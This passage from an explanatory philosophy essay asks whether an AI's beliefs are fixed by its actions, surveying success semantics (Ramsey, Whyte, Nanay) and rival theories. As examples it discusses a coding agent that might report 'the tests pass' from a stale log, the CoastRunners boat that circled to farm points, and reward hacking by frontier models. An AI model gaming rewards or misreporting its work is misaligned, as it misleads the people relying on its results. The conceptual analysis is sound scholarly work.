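# Whether an AI system's beliefs can be individuated by the actions they produce

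## The question and the theories that answer it

A belief is the state of taking something to be true. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a belief that belief rather than another. According to one family of answers, which goes back at least to the 1920s, what a belief is about depends on what the believer does because of it. AI systems now carry out long tasks in complicated environments, so they are good test cases for this idea, though philosophers still disagree about whether they believe anything.

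A coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text) with access to tools such as a code editor and a file system. Suppose a user asks one to fix a bug. The agent edits two files, runs the project's tests, which check whether the code does what it should, and replies "the tests pass". Does it believe that they pass? If it believes something, what makes that a belief about the tests, rather than about the log file it has just read or about what the user would like to hear?

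Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), believing in this sense requires neither reflection nor uncertainty, so people believe, for example, that they have heads. The content of a belief is how it represents the world, and we usually state it by giving its truth condition, the circumstances in which the belief is true. A desire also has content, but an agent with an unsatisfied desire has not thereby made a mistake. If the tests fail, an agent that believes they pass is mistaken, while an agent that only wants them to pass is not.

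To individuate a belief is to determine which belief a state is and what distinguishes it from other beliefs. The coding agent shows why this is hard. Its state might be the belief that the tests pass, that the log ends with "passed", or that the user will accept the work. In an ordinary session, all three are true. But if the log is left over from yesterday and today's code is broken, the log can end with "passed" even though the tests now fail.

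### Actions as evidence and actions as what makes a belief

Everyone in this debate agrees that we can learn something about beliefs from actions. They disagree about whether being disposed to act as though something is true is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "tantamount to" believing it, or only an outward sign of believing it. The constitutive claim is that actions make a belief the belief it is. The weaker, evidential claim is that actions are good evidence of what a system believes.

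The evidential claim can hold when the constitutive claim fails. Suppose the agent's belief is an inner state that it enters when it reads the log. In nearly every session that state leads to the report, so a user who sees the report can infer the state with some confidence, much as a doctor infers measles from a rash. But the state and the report are distinct, because each can occur without the other. If the session crashes after the agent reads the log but before it writes anything, the state has occurred without the report. If a developer adds code that appends "the tests pass" to every reply, the report appears whether or not the agent is in that state.

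A defender of the constitutive claim has a good reply to this. A belief consists in everything the agent would do across a wide range of circumstances, such as stop debugging, merge the change, answer "yes" when someone asks, and look for some other cause when the site breaks an hour later. The agent in the crashed session had those dispositions, and the appended sentence does not supply them. So the example refutes only a crude version of the claim, on which the report alone makes the belief. The better version is harder to check because an agent never gets the chance to do most of what it would do.

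If researchers accurately predict a model's beliefs from its behaviour, they support the evidential claim, which both sides already accept. To support the constitutive claim, they would need a case where the behaviour indicates one content and the inner workings or the history indicate another, and a reason to favour the first. Millière and Buckner (2026) also point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of competence. A model may pass a test because its training data contained the answers, then fail on a trivial variation. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

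### How the systems are built and trained

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. Given an input, every unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein stress that activations are temporary, while the weights are more permanent and encode what the model has learned. They suggest a parallel with the distinction between standing beliefs, which the weights would store, and beliefs that are active at the moment, which the activations would carry. If the coding agent has a belief about this morning's tests, that belief must be in the activations that the log produces, since the developers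 finished training the weights before anyone ran those tests.

Training usually begins with text prediction. Developers take a corpus that may run to trillions of words and feed the network the opening of a passage. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

An algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over the corpus produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on example conversations.

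Developers then train the model on judgements of its own output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank the model's replies, and developers turn those judgements into a reward signal, a number that the training process uses to make some outputs more likely and others less. For tasks with checkable results, a program can produce the number instead, for example by running tests on the model's code or comparing its solution to an equation with an answer key. Reinforcement learning researchers call the system they train a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a coding agent, counting a whole command as the action is often more convenient.

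A reward signal changes a system, but the system need not want the reward. Usually the network never receives the reward as an input. After the model acts, the training algorithm uses the reward to decide which way and how far to move the weights. Once training stops, the policy keeps acting without a score. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the network represents the reward, and it could hardly want the reward without representing it. A policy might come to aim at its score, because keeping track of the scorer can sometimes help it score higher. Finding out whether it does requires examining the particular system, because the training method alone does not settle the question.

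Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which people infer that predicting tokens is all a model does because developers pretrained it to minimise errors in predicting the next token. Inferring that a model wants reward because reward shaped it confuses the training objective with the finished system in much the same way. Their survey also covers an account by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that separates agency from desire. On his account, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Desire requires more, including the use of goals in practical reasoning and a coherent set of goals that the system acquired through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from designers, so they don't meet these requirements. If Butlin is right, theories that define belief in terms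 of desire can't be applied to most present agents, because those agents have no desires.

### Where the theories look

Theories of content differ mainly in whether they look at a system's output, its inner organisation or its history.

According to success semantics, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1927 and J. T. Whyte later turned into a definition, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it causes succeed. An action succeeds if it fulfils the believer's desires. If the coding agent wants working code, and merging the change produces working code exactly when the tests pass, then the belief that causes the merge is that the tests pass.

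Dispositionalism also concerns output, but a much wider range of it. It holds that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways across many circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates the view with an alien called Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and fits in perfectly. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines even if we know almost nothing about the inside of his head. The standard objection, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in the 1950s, is that no belief produces a fixed set of behaviours. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think that umbrellas work. Many recent dispositionalists accept this and mention other beliefs and desires in their definitions, so they give up on explaining belief in terms of outward behaviour alone.

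Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson deal with the same difficulty by assigning beliefs and desires together. In their view, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions on the assumption that it is rational. Robert Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire belong to the same tradition. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents a natural fit for this view, since it is easy to describe one as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and a plan for doing so. They also have reservations. The user's instructions supply the goal, and the agent's tendencies, which come from pretraining, later training and prompts, may not form a coherent set of desires.

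According to representationalism, to believe that the tests pass is to have an inner state that carries that content and plays the role of a belief, meaning that it can be used to draw inferences and to work out how to get what one wants. A sentence stored somewhere in the system that nothing else ever drew on would not qualify. This leaves open how the inner state gets its content.

One answer is that a state represents something by carrying information about it. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of p. Closely related causal theories hold that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them, to use the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content*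 (2010). On structural accounts, a set of inner states represents a domain when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein note that several different sets of things can have the same structure, so the mirroring does not by itself determine which of them the states are about.

According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what the state, or the mechanism using it, was selected to do. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and on one such theory the states represent those objects because responding to them helped earlier toads catch flies. For a neural network, training would have to stand in for natural selection.

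Several of these views can be combined, and many philosophers combine them in functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositionalism as a limiting case of functionalism that keeps the effects and drops the causes. A purely action-based account likewise leaves out what caused a belief. Whether the coding agent read the log or guessed makes no difference to such an account, unless it also affects what the agent does or would do next.

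### What a theory of content has to deliver

A theory of content should assign a reasonably determinate content. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down into the oxygen-poor water where they do well. The magnet could represent either magnetic north or oxygen-poor water. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the usual complaint against teleosemantics is that it cannot assign determinate functions to the mechanisms involved, and so cannot assign determinate contents. Action-based theories face the same complaint, because one action can serve several purposes. Dennett and Davidson partly reject the demand for determinacy, because they think that when two interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which is correct. Some indeterminacy is tolerable, but a theory would be of little use if it could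 not distinguish a belief that the tests pass from a belief that the user will be pleased, because that is roughly the difference between an honest report and flattery.

The theory also has to leave room for false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends both on the weather and on its being a belief that today is sunny rather than, say, that today is hot. Simple theories rule out error by including the causes of mistakes in the content. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog never misperceives anything. Similarly, if stale logs sometimes cause the state behind the coding agent's report, the content becomes "the tests pass or the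 log is stale", which a stale log cannot make false. The usual repair is to appeal to what the state is supposed to respond to, as determined by selection or a designer's intentions. An action-based theory has to identify error through failed actions instead, so it needs a standard of success that an agent can fail to meet. If success only requires that the user accept the report, every false report the user accepts will count as the product of a true belief.

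Finally, contents have to explain behaviour. We say that the agent stopped debugging because it believed that the tests passed, and that the release went smoothly because the belief was true. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that theories which define content by success tie the two too closely for content to explain success. If a true belief is by definition one held in the conditions where the resulting action succeeds, then "it succeeded because the belief was true" seems to explain no more than "it succeeded because conditions were right for success". *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that attributions of content still allow good explanations of success. A single belief usually leads to many actions, such as merging the change, telling a colleague and scheduling the release, and a theory could, for example, use all of them to fix one truth condition. Citing that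 condition would then explain the smooth release by a specific fact, that the tests passed.

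## Ramsey's chicken: the success account in full

The idea that successful action settles what a belief is about comes from a short passage in Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote the opening paper and G. E. Moore replied. Ramsey's subject is judgement. He thinks there is no separate problem about truth, because to say that it is true that Caesar died is only to say that Caesar died. For him, the task is to explain what makes a state of mind the judgement that Caesar died rather than some other judgement, and this also explains what it takes for the judgement to be true.

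Ramsey uses the chicken to discuss what a belief consists of on the believer's side. We can say that a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating those caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. In that case, Ramsey suggests, the mental side of the belief is just parts of the chicken's behaviour, and that behaviour is connected to poison by being useful if and only if the caterpillars are actually poisonous. More generally, if some actions are useful if and only if p, we might call those actions a belief that p, and the belief is true if p. This is a very strong form of the constitutive claim, since it identifies the belief with the actions instead of treating them as signs or results of it.

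To illustrate the condition, suppose eating a harmless caterpillar is worth 1 to the chicken, eating a poisonous one is worth −10, and leaving a caterpillar alone is worth 0. Leaving it alone is better than eating it if it is poisonous (0 against −10) and worse if it is harmless (0 against 1). A chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars misses meals and gains nothing, which on this account makes its belief false. So Ramsey can allow for error without mentioning what caused the behaviour.

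### Why "poisonous"?

Ramsey gives the content of the chicken's belief as "poisonous", but his formula may not support that word over others, such as "nasty-tasting". Suppose a caterpillar tastes foul but is nourishing. If "useful" means good for the chicken's health, avoiding the caterpillar is useless, and the belief is about harm. If "useful" means sparing the chicken an unpleasant experience, avoiding it is useful, and the belief is about taste. Ramsey never says which he means. He does mention the chicken's unpleasant experiences, but they explain how it came to behave as it does, and the formula depends only on when the behaviour is useful.

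"Harmful to chickens" is harder to rule out. A chicken gains nothing by avoiding a caterpillar that is poisonous to people but not to chickens, but it does gain by avoiding a non-poisonous one whose spines would stick in its throat. In both cases, whether avoidance is useful depends on whether the caterpillar would harm the chicken, so Ramsey's own formula favours that content, unless he meant "poisonous" as shorthand for it. Leaving the caterpillar alone is also useful when a hawk is watching its leaf, even if the caterpillar is harmless. Strictly, then, leaving it alone is useful exactly when the chicken would do worse by eating it. If we work out a belief's content from a single kind of action, we get little more than that the action is worth doing.

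A defender can reply that a chicken's beliefs really are that coarse, and this seems right. A bird that only eats caterpillars or leaves them alone has no use for a distinction between poison and spines, and it would be odd to insist that it believes a caterpillar is poisonous rather than spiny. But a person who believes that a caterpillar is poisonous could also put it out for rats or send it to a laboratory that collects toxins, and those actions would fail if the caterpillar had spines but no poison. For people, then, the theory has to cover many different actions with many different aims.

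Ramsey does not offer the formula as a theory of human belief in general. He leaves the chicken after a paragraph and turns to beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, which he considers a more proper subject for logic. At the end of the paper he still appeals to effects, saying that the meaning of a sentence should be defined by the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely by its possible causes and effects. He adds, "Of this I feel certain, but of nothing more definite."

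### Whyte's version

J. T. Whyte turned this into a general theory in his 1990 paper "Success Semantics". He begins with the idea that it matters whether our beliefs are true because we act on them, and acting on true ones gets us what we want. He then reverses the explanation and uses success to say what a belief's truth condition is.

Like the dispositionalists who answered Chisholm, he has to bring in desires. Take Nora, who believes that there is beer in the fridge. If she wants a beer, she walks to the fridge. If she wants to save money, she leaves beer off the shopping list. If she wants neither, she may do nothing at all. Whyte therefore considers every desire with which the belief could combine. On the formula that Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes from him, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it would cause fulfil the desires that help to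 cause them. Write A(B, D) for the action that belief B and desire D would together cause. Then p is the truth condition of B when:

for every desire D, if p, then A(B, D) fulfils D

The belief is now a state that causes actions, whereas Ramsey had identified it with the actions themselves. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, warn against confusing the truth condition with the result of the action. The result depends on what Nora wants, such as a drink or a smaller grocery bill, but the truth condition is what must hold in the world for her to succeed, whichever goal she pursues. The condition p must also be the least demanding one that guarantees success. If beer in the fridge guarantees success, so does beer in the fridge on a Tuesday, and without this requirement we could credit Nora with a belief about the day of the week.

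Whyte's formula has "if" where Ramsey's had "if and only if". One reason for caution about "only if" is that people with false beliefs can succeed by luck. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) describes someone who believes that the four o'clock train to London leaves at five, but who catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte answers that a false belief may sometimes lead to success, but some of the actions it could cause would fail. For example, if the traveller tells a friend with an accurate watch to be there for five, the friend will miss the train.

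Suppose that Nora wants a beer and sets off for the fridge. The presence of beer in the fridge doesn't guarantee that she gets one. She also has to be right about where the fridge is and which bottles are beer, her legs have to carry her across the room, the door has to open, and her brother must not get there first. If p has to guarantee success, it seems that p must include all these conditions, yet nobody thinks that Nora's belief about the beer is partly a belief about her legs.

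Most of the argument over success semantics concerns these extra conditions. Another problem is that desires, the other half of the formula, also have contents, which the theory has not yet explained.

### The circle between belief and desire

The obvious account of desire mirrors the account of belief, but together the two are circular. On this account, a desire's fulfilment condition is whatever the actions it causes are sure to bring about if the beliefs behind those actions are true. Nora's state is a desire for beer because acting on it brings her beer when her beliefs are true. But we need the contents of her desires to find the contents of her beliefs, and vice versa.

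Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, looks at two attempts to accommodate the circle. The first uses a standard method for defining several theoretical terms at once, in which we replace the terms with variables and say that there are states related in such-and-such ways. Applied to Whyte's two principles, this method yields the claim that two kinds of state jointly produce behaviour, and that the behaviour gives states of one kind a certain property when states of the other kind have a certain other property. This claim is too thin even to determine which property is truth and which is fulfilment. The second attempt, by Dokic and Engel, argues that the circle is harmless so long as we have independent evidence for attributing either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad objects that this turns a theory of what gives beliefs their content into a rule for finding out what people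 believe. Such a rule would support only the evidential claim.

Whyte's own solution, in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), is to find some desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. He starts from Bertrand Russell's idea that getting what you want makes the desire go away. When Nora drinks a beer, she stops wanting one. But many things end a desire without fulfilling it. A hard blow to the stomach can end a desire for lunch, and so can a glass of sour milk, the example in Chandler (2006), *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*. So Whyte adds a condition about reinforcement. As Chandler reconstructs it, an outcome G is what a desire D is for when:

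1. D causes some action, the action causes G, and G makes D go away.
2. D's going away in this manner makes D more likely to cause the same action in future.

Sour milk fails the second condition, because nobody who has lost their appetite from it goes back for more the next time they are hungry. Shojaeenejad adds that we have to read the conditions counterfactually. Nora's desire can be for beer even if she has never drunk any, as long as beer would end the desire and encourage her to repeat whatever got it for her. Whyte treats the wish for a second cup of tea as a different desire from the wish for the first, so the account can allow that people often want another cup after drinking one.

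The account still goes wrong when people can't tell what they have got. Whyte's example is someone who wants cherries and eats imitation cherries that taste exactly the same. The imitations end the desire and reinforce the behaviour, so they meet both conditions for being what the person wanted, just as real cherries would. A desire can also be satisfied without both conditions being met. If you want cherries and someone forces them down your throat while you are paralysed, you have eaten cherries, but you did nothing that the experience could reinforce.

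So Whyte restricts the account to normal conditions, which he identifies by asking what would go on satisfying the desire however much the person's perception improved. With a better palate, they would notice the imitation cherries, which would then stop satisfying them. He can't define normal conditions as those in which people are satisfied by exactly what they wanted, because that would assume the contents he is trying to explain. He can't define them as the usual conditions either, since people might usually make the mistake. Anandi Hattiangadi replies that we can't say which changes in perception are improvements without assuming something about what the person wants. The beer case seems to support her. A palate that could tell every strain of yeast apart might leave Nora disappointed with nine beers in ten, but it wouldn't follow that she had never wanted those nine.

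Shojaeenejad repairs the theory by starting from simpler desires for sensations, such as a cherry-like taste. Imitation cherries fulfil that desire, so the mistaken satisfactions disappear. But the theory then begins with desires about the agent's own experiences, and must use them to explain beliefs and desires about external things such as beer and fridges.

Chandler doubts that Whyte can work outwards from the basic desires. Many desires could never satisfy the reinforcement condition. A wish to be cremated, for example, comes true only after the person has died. Whyte plans to use the basic desires to find the contents of some beliefs, and then use those beliefs to find the contents of the remaining desires. But his formula for belief refers to any desire the belief would combine with. If Nora's belief about the beer combines only with her basic desire for beer, we can't use it to find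 the content of any other desire. If it also combines with other desires, we need to know their contents before we can work out the content of the belief, but the belief was supposed to help us find them.

Shojaeenejad's version assigns contents in levels. The simplest beliefs get their contents from the simplest desires alone, those beliefs then give contents to slightly more complex desires, and so on. This avoids Chandler's objection because the bottom level no longer refers to "any desire". But it also leaves fewer actions to compare at that level, which makes it harder to separate a belief's content from the other conditions of success.

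A chicken can learn to avoid a caterpillar from a foul taste or a prompt stomach ache, but not from a slow, tasteless poison. So if reinforcement determines what the chicken wants, as Whyte's clause says, its belief is probably about nastiness. David Papineau, who adds biological function to the theory, has more reason to say that the belief is about harm.

### Other beliefs and unforeseen obstacles

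The success of Nora's trip to the fridge also depends partly on whether her other beliefs are true. In a 2005 essay that Nanay quotes, Simon Blackburn remarks that someone who is right about one fact may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head, waiting to misdirect action". The standard reply is to compare several actions based on the same belief.

| What Nora wants | What she does | What she has to be right about |
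|---|---|---|
| A drink | Goes to the kitchen | There is beer in the fridge; the fridge is in the kitchen |
| To please a guest | Offers him a beer | There is beer in the fridge; the guest likes beer |
| To save money | Leaves beer off the shopping list | There is beer in the fridge; it will last until Saturday |

Only the beer appears in every row, so the shared belief is about the beer. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations. Each action gives one equation with several unknowns, and with enough equations we can work out each unknown. The reply seems adequate as far as other beliefs are concerned.

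It does less for conditions about which Nora has no beliefs. As Robert Brandom wrote in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994), "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to success. Dokic and Engel illustrate this with a glass that someone has glued to a table. I try to lift it and fail. I didn't believe it was stuck, but that doesn't mean I believed it wasn't. They also cite John Perry, who points out that reaching for a drink would go wrong in weak gravity. If every failure requires a false belief, anyone who reaches for a glass must have a belief about the strength of gravity.

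Whyte accepts something close to this. In his view, people who act always believe that nothing will get in their way. If the fridge door has frozen shut, Nora's belief that nothing would get in her way was false, so her failure isn't a counterexample. Nanay answers with a dilemma about what this extra belief is. If it is a belief that people need in order to act, there is little reason to think they have it, because Nora can act as long as she doesn't believe she will fail. People often try things they aren't sure will work, and the belief that they have a chance can be true even when they fail. If it is instead defined as whatever belief would guarantee success if it and the others were true, then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only because of that definition.

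Dokic and Engel defend Whyte's principle with a notion of implicit belief. You can implicitly believe something you have never considered, provided that your experience of acting would justify believing it. When I successfully drink from a glass, I am in a position to know that it wasn't stuck to the table. González de Prado Salas points out that this works only when the action succeeds. The theory needs a false belief when the action fails, but when Nora tugs at a door that doesn't move, her experience doesn't justify her in thinking that nothing is in the way.

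He goes on to argue that such beliefs wouldn't save the theory even if people had them. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling, and puts pasta in it. If the pasta is rotten, the cooking fails although the belief is true. So we compare another action, using the water to calibrate a thermometer at 100°C. Rotten pasta doesn't matter there, but salt does, because very salty water boils at a higher temperature. Comparing the two actions keeps both the pasta and the salt out of the belief. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, and so would someone knocking over the pot. We can add further actions to exclude these obstacles, but we can also think of more obstacles, even a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions that the person would base on this belief. There is no end to the possible obstacles, but the person has only so many dispositions to act, and animals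 and small children have even fewer.

A clause about the wizard would affect which beliefs count as true, even though it would not change any prediction about the cook. If "and nobody knocks over the pot" remains in the truth condition, then on this theory the belief that the water is boiling is false whenever somebody knocks over the pot a second later, even though the water was boiling.

Subtracting the conditions a belief shares with unrelated beliefs would remove gravity, because almost everything we do depends on it. But González de Prado Salas notes that this method, which Brandom had considered, also removes genuine content that different beliefs have in common. Nora's beliefs that there is beer in the fridge and that there is milk in the fridge both require a fridge, and we don't want to subtract that condition.

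Blackburn defends success semantics by asking what explains our successes when we do succeed, without claiming that success is guaranteed. On his version, part of a belief refers to a certain thing if actions based on beliefs containing that part typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. Nora's word or idea for the fridge refers to the fridge because facts about the fridge help explain her success when she gets a drink from it. If the door sticks and she gets no drink, there is no success to explain, so the case is not an objection to his account.

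But favourable background conditions also help explain success. When a bird catches an insect, it succeeds partly because the air is still enough to fly in. Blackburn suggests that explanations are contrastive, picking out what made the difference and so excluding things like oxygen and gravity. González de Prado Salas replies that what we mention in an explanation depends on what we want to know. Someone studying flight would mention the air and might leave out the insect's path, though the bird is more likely to represent the path. He doesn't claim this is decisive, and Blackburn's version does handle failure better than Whyte's. But if what a belief is about depends on which explanations interest us, success semantics moves closer to interpretationism.

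### Beliefs that lead to no action

Ramsey saw that a belief "may lead to no action at all, except in particular circumstances". The usual reply relies on the word "would" in Whyte's formula. Nora may never get up from the sofa, but what she would do if she wanted a beer determines what she believes. Dokic and Engel make the same point against the complaint that useful beliefs are often false. The theory covers all the actions a belief would lead to, not only the few that someone performs.

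This is convincing for beer, but less so for the belief that it rained in Rome on the night before Caesar died. Someone who holds that belief might give it as an answer in a quiz, but whether they win the point depends on what is written on the quizmaster's card. They might bet on it, but the bookmaker will pay out according to what historians say. In any realistic case, success depends on somebody's evidence about the weather and not on the weather itself, so the formula seems to assign the content that the records indicate rain. Adding a desire to say only what is true would make the account circular, because what fulfils that desire depends on the belief's truth condition, which is what we are trying to find.

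A better reply is to build the content of rarely used beliefs from their parts. Shojaeenejad reports that Whyte suggested something like this. If a certain bakery is the only thing that figures in the truth conditions of every belief containing a certain concept, then the concept refers to that bakery. People act on beliefs about rain every day, so actions involving umbrellas and washing lines can fix the reference of the concept of rain, which then keeps that reference in the belief about Rome. Blackburn states his theory in terms of parts for a similar reason, to handle sentences that people seldom or never use. Success would then settle the content of most beliefs only indirectly, and the theory would need an account of how parts combine into whole beliefs.

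### Beliefs held with less than certainty

Whyte's formula treats belief as all or nothing, but people act on hunches. Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays 10 if a certain horse wins. Nora's credence that it will win, meaning the probability she assigns to this, is 0.3. Her expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so if she wants money it makes sense to take the bet. The bet succeeds only if the horse wins. If the success of this action determines the content of the state that led her to bet, then that state is the belief that the horse will win, even though Nora thinks it will probably lose.

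*Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (Tang 2014) gives a related example. Ida has a credence of 0.5 in p and accepts a bet that pays her $500 if p is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her partial belief that p has led to an action that, if p is false, fulfils her desire for money.

Defenders of the theory reply that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee the success of the actions it would cause if it were a full belief. If Nora were certain that the horse would win, she might bet her savings on it, and that bet too would succeed only if the horse won. Dokic and Engel add that decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty, can't assign a degree to a belief until the belief has a content, so they think full belief comes before partial belief.

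Tang argues that this reply is unsatisfactory, and there is good reason to agree. The reply assumes that we know which full belief Nora's state would become. But a credence of 0.3 that the horse will win is also a credence of 0.7 that it won't, so the corresponding full belief could be certainty that it will win or certainty that it won't. We can choose between them if we already know that her state is a weak belief in a win, but that is the content the theory was meant to supply. We might instead look inside Nora for some signal that grows stronger as the evidence for a win comes in, and take its upper limit as the full belief. In that case her inner organisation partly determines the content.

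Another option is to look at all the bets she would take. Nora would pay up to 3 for a ticket that pays 10 if the horse wins, and up to 7 for one that pays 10 if it loses. Assuming that she wants money and chooses rationally, we can infer from this pattern both what she is uncertain about and how uncertain she is. But this is an interpretationist's method, because it relies on what she would choose rather than on the conditions under which her choices succeed. The issue matters because, as Ramsey wrote in a line that Dokic and Engel quote, "all our lives we are in a sense betting".

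### Nanay's smaller theory

Nanay thinks the objections defeat Whyte's theory as an account of belief, and he proposes to keep it as an account of a simpler mental state. Just before you pick up an apple, you must in some way represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is, or you couldn't aim your hand, open it to the right width or lift with the right force. Nanay calls the mental states that immediately precede action in this way "pragmatic representations". Animals that chase prey or run from predators need them too, so the theory again applies to creatures like Ramsey's chicken.

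Nanay argues that the states that guide our actions aren't beliefs. If you put on goggles that shift everything you see to the left and try to throw a ball into a basket, you miss at first but learn to hit it with practice. When you take the goggles off, you miss again until you readjust. While you readjust, Nanay says, the basket's apparent location stays the same and you don't change your mind about where it is. But something that guides your throw changes, so it can't be a belief that you infer from your beliefs about where the basket is.

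Nanay also replaces the guarantee with a probability. If a pragmatic representation is correct, success is more likely than if it is incorrect:

P(success | correct) > P(success | incorrect)

Correctness now only has to make success more likely, so an unforeseen obstacle, such as the apple exploding when you touch it, is no longer a counterexample. Nanay requires the inequality to hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Nora's belief about the beer doesn't meet this requirement, because its truth helps her only if she has the right other beliefs, whereas representing the apple's position correctly helps you grasp it whatever else you believe. A pragmatic representation's correctness condition is therefore the condition that raises, in this strong sense, the probability that the action it guides will succeed. Since correctness also helps with smaller actions such as reaching, Nanay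 adds that the action must not be a proper part of a larger one whose success the representation makes more likely.

The contents that result are narrow, and Nanay is happy with that. Suppose Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. Her movement is the same under either name, and the representation that guides her hand specifies where his face is but not who he is. Her beliefs and earlier intentions represent his identity. Gordon Foxall and João Pinheiro have since explored what the proposal implies for experimental psychology in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*.

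González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions raise the probability of success. A frog in the northern hemisphere might represent a fly as being at a certain point and shoot its tongue there. It is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is at that point than if it isn't. It is also more likely to catch the fly if the fly is somewhere in the northern hemisphere than if it is in the southern. Because the tongue sometimes drifts to the right, the frog is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of the point than if it is anywhere else in the universe. These conditions can't all be the content of the frog's representation, and the first and third are incompatible.

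The content also can't be the condition that raises the probability of success most. Suppose the frog represents the fly only as being somewhere within a small region, and tends to aim for the middle, so that it catches 9 flies in 10 at the centre but only 5 in 10 across the region as a whole. The fly's being at the centre then raises the probability more than its being in the region, although the frog represents only the region. Adding that there is no gust of wind and no falling leaf would raise the probability further, so the endless list of obstacles would be part of the content again.

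Nanay could say that the right condition is the one that most raises the probability of success in normal circumstances, when nothing interferes. The frog that aims for the middle would still be a problem, since nothing interferes with it. He would also have to say which circumstances are normal without relying on what the frog represents. González de Prado Salas observes that if Nanay could do that, Whyte could use the same definition to say that true beliefs guarantee success in normal circumstances, and the probabilities would be unnecessary.

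## Agents that earn reward without doing the task: what counts as success?

In Whyte's formula, an action succeeds if it fulfils the desires that helped to cause it. This is easy to apply to Nora, since we know roughly what it is to want a beer. For an artificial agent, success could mean at least three things: doing what its designer wanted, collecting a high reward, or reaching the goal it has actually learned to pursue, which may be neither what the designer wanted nor what training rewarded. An action can meet one of these standards and fail another when training goes badly, but when training goes well it meets all three, which makes it hard to tell which one matters for content.

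### The boat that circled for points

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the object of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

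Google DeepMind (2020) describes these points as a shaping reward, which is a reward that designers add for steps toward a goal to make the goal easier to learn. One safe kind of shaping reward adds reward when the agent moves to a better position and subtracts the same amount if it moves back, so going in a circle earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, so circling earned the most points.

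Suppose some state of the network makes the boat turn back into the lagoon, and this state is a belief. A network this simple may have no beliefs, but Ramsey was willing to attribute a belief to a chicken. According to success semantics, the belief's content is the condition under which turning back succeeds, and that condition depends on the standard of success.

| Standard of success | Turning back succeeds if and only if | True in the game? | True if the targets stopped paying points? |
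|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's aim | Circling the lagoon gets the boat to the finish quickly | No | No |
| The reward signal | Another lap earns more points than carrying on with the race | Yes | No |
| The learned goal (say, knocking over targets) | The targets are standing again when the boat reaches them | Yes | Yes |

So the same turn could express a false belief about the route, a true belief about points or a true belief about targets. The last column covers the case where someone disconnects the targets from the score after training. Because its weights would no longer change, the boat would probably keep circling unless its network responded to a score on the screen. Its belief would now be false by the reward standard but still true by the learned-goal standard.

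Judging the boat by its designers' purpose gives an implausible account of what it believed. According to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the boat's network had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play. If we say it was wrong about the way to the finish, we credit it with an opinion on a subject it had never had to deal with. We do judge a fuel gauge by its designers' purpose, and say that it misrepresents the level in the tank when it sticks at "full", because its makers connected it to a float that moves with the fuel. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, rewarded points and only assumed that progress round the course would follow.

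### The runner that ignored the coin

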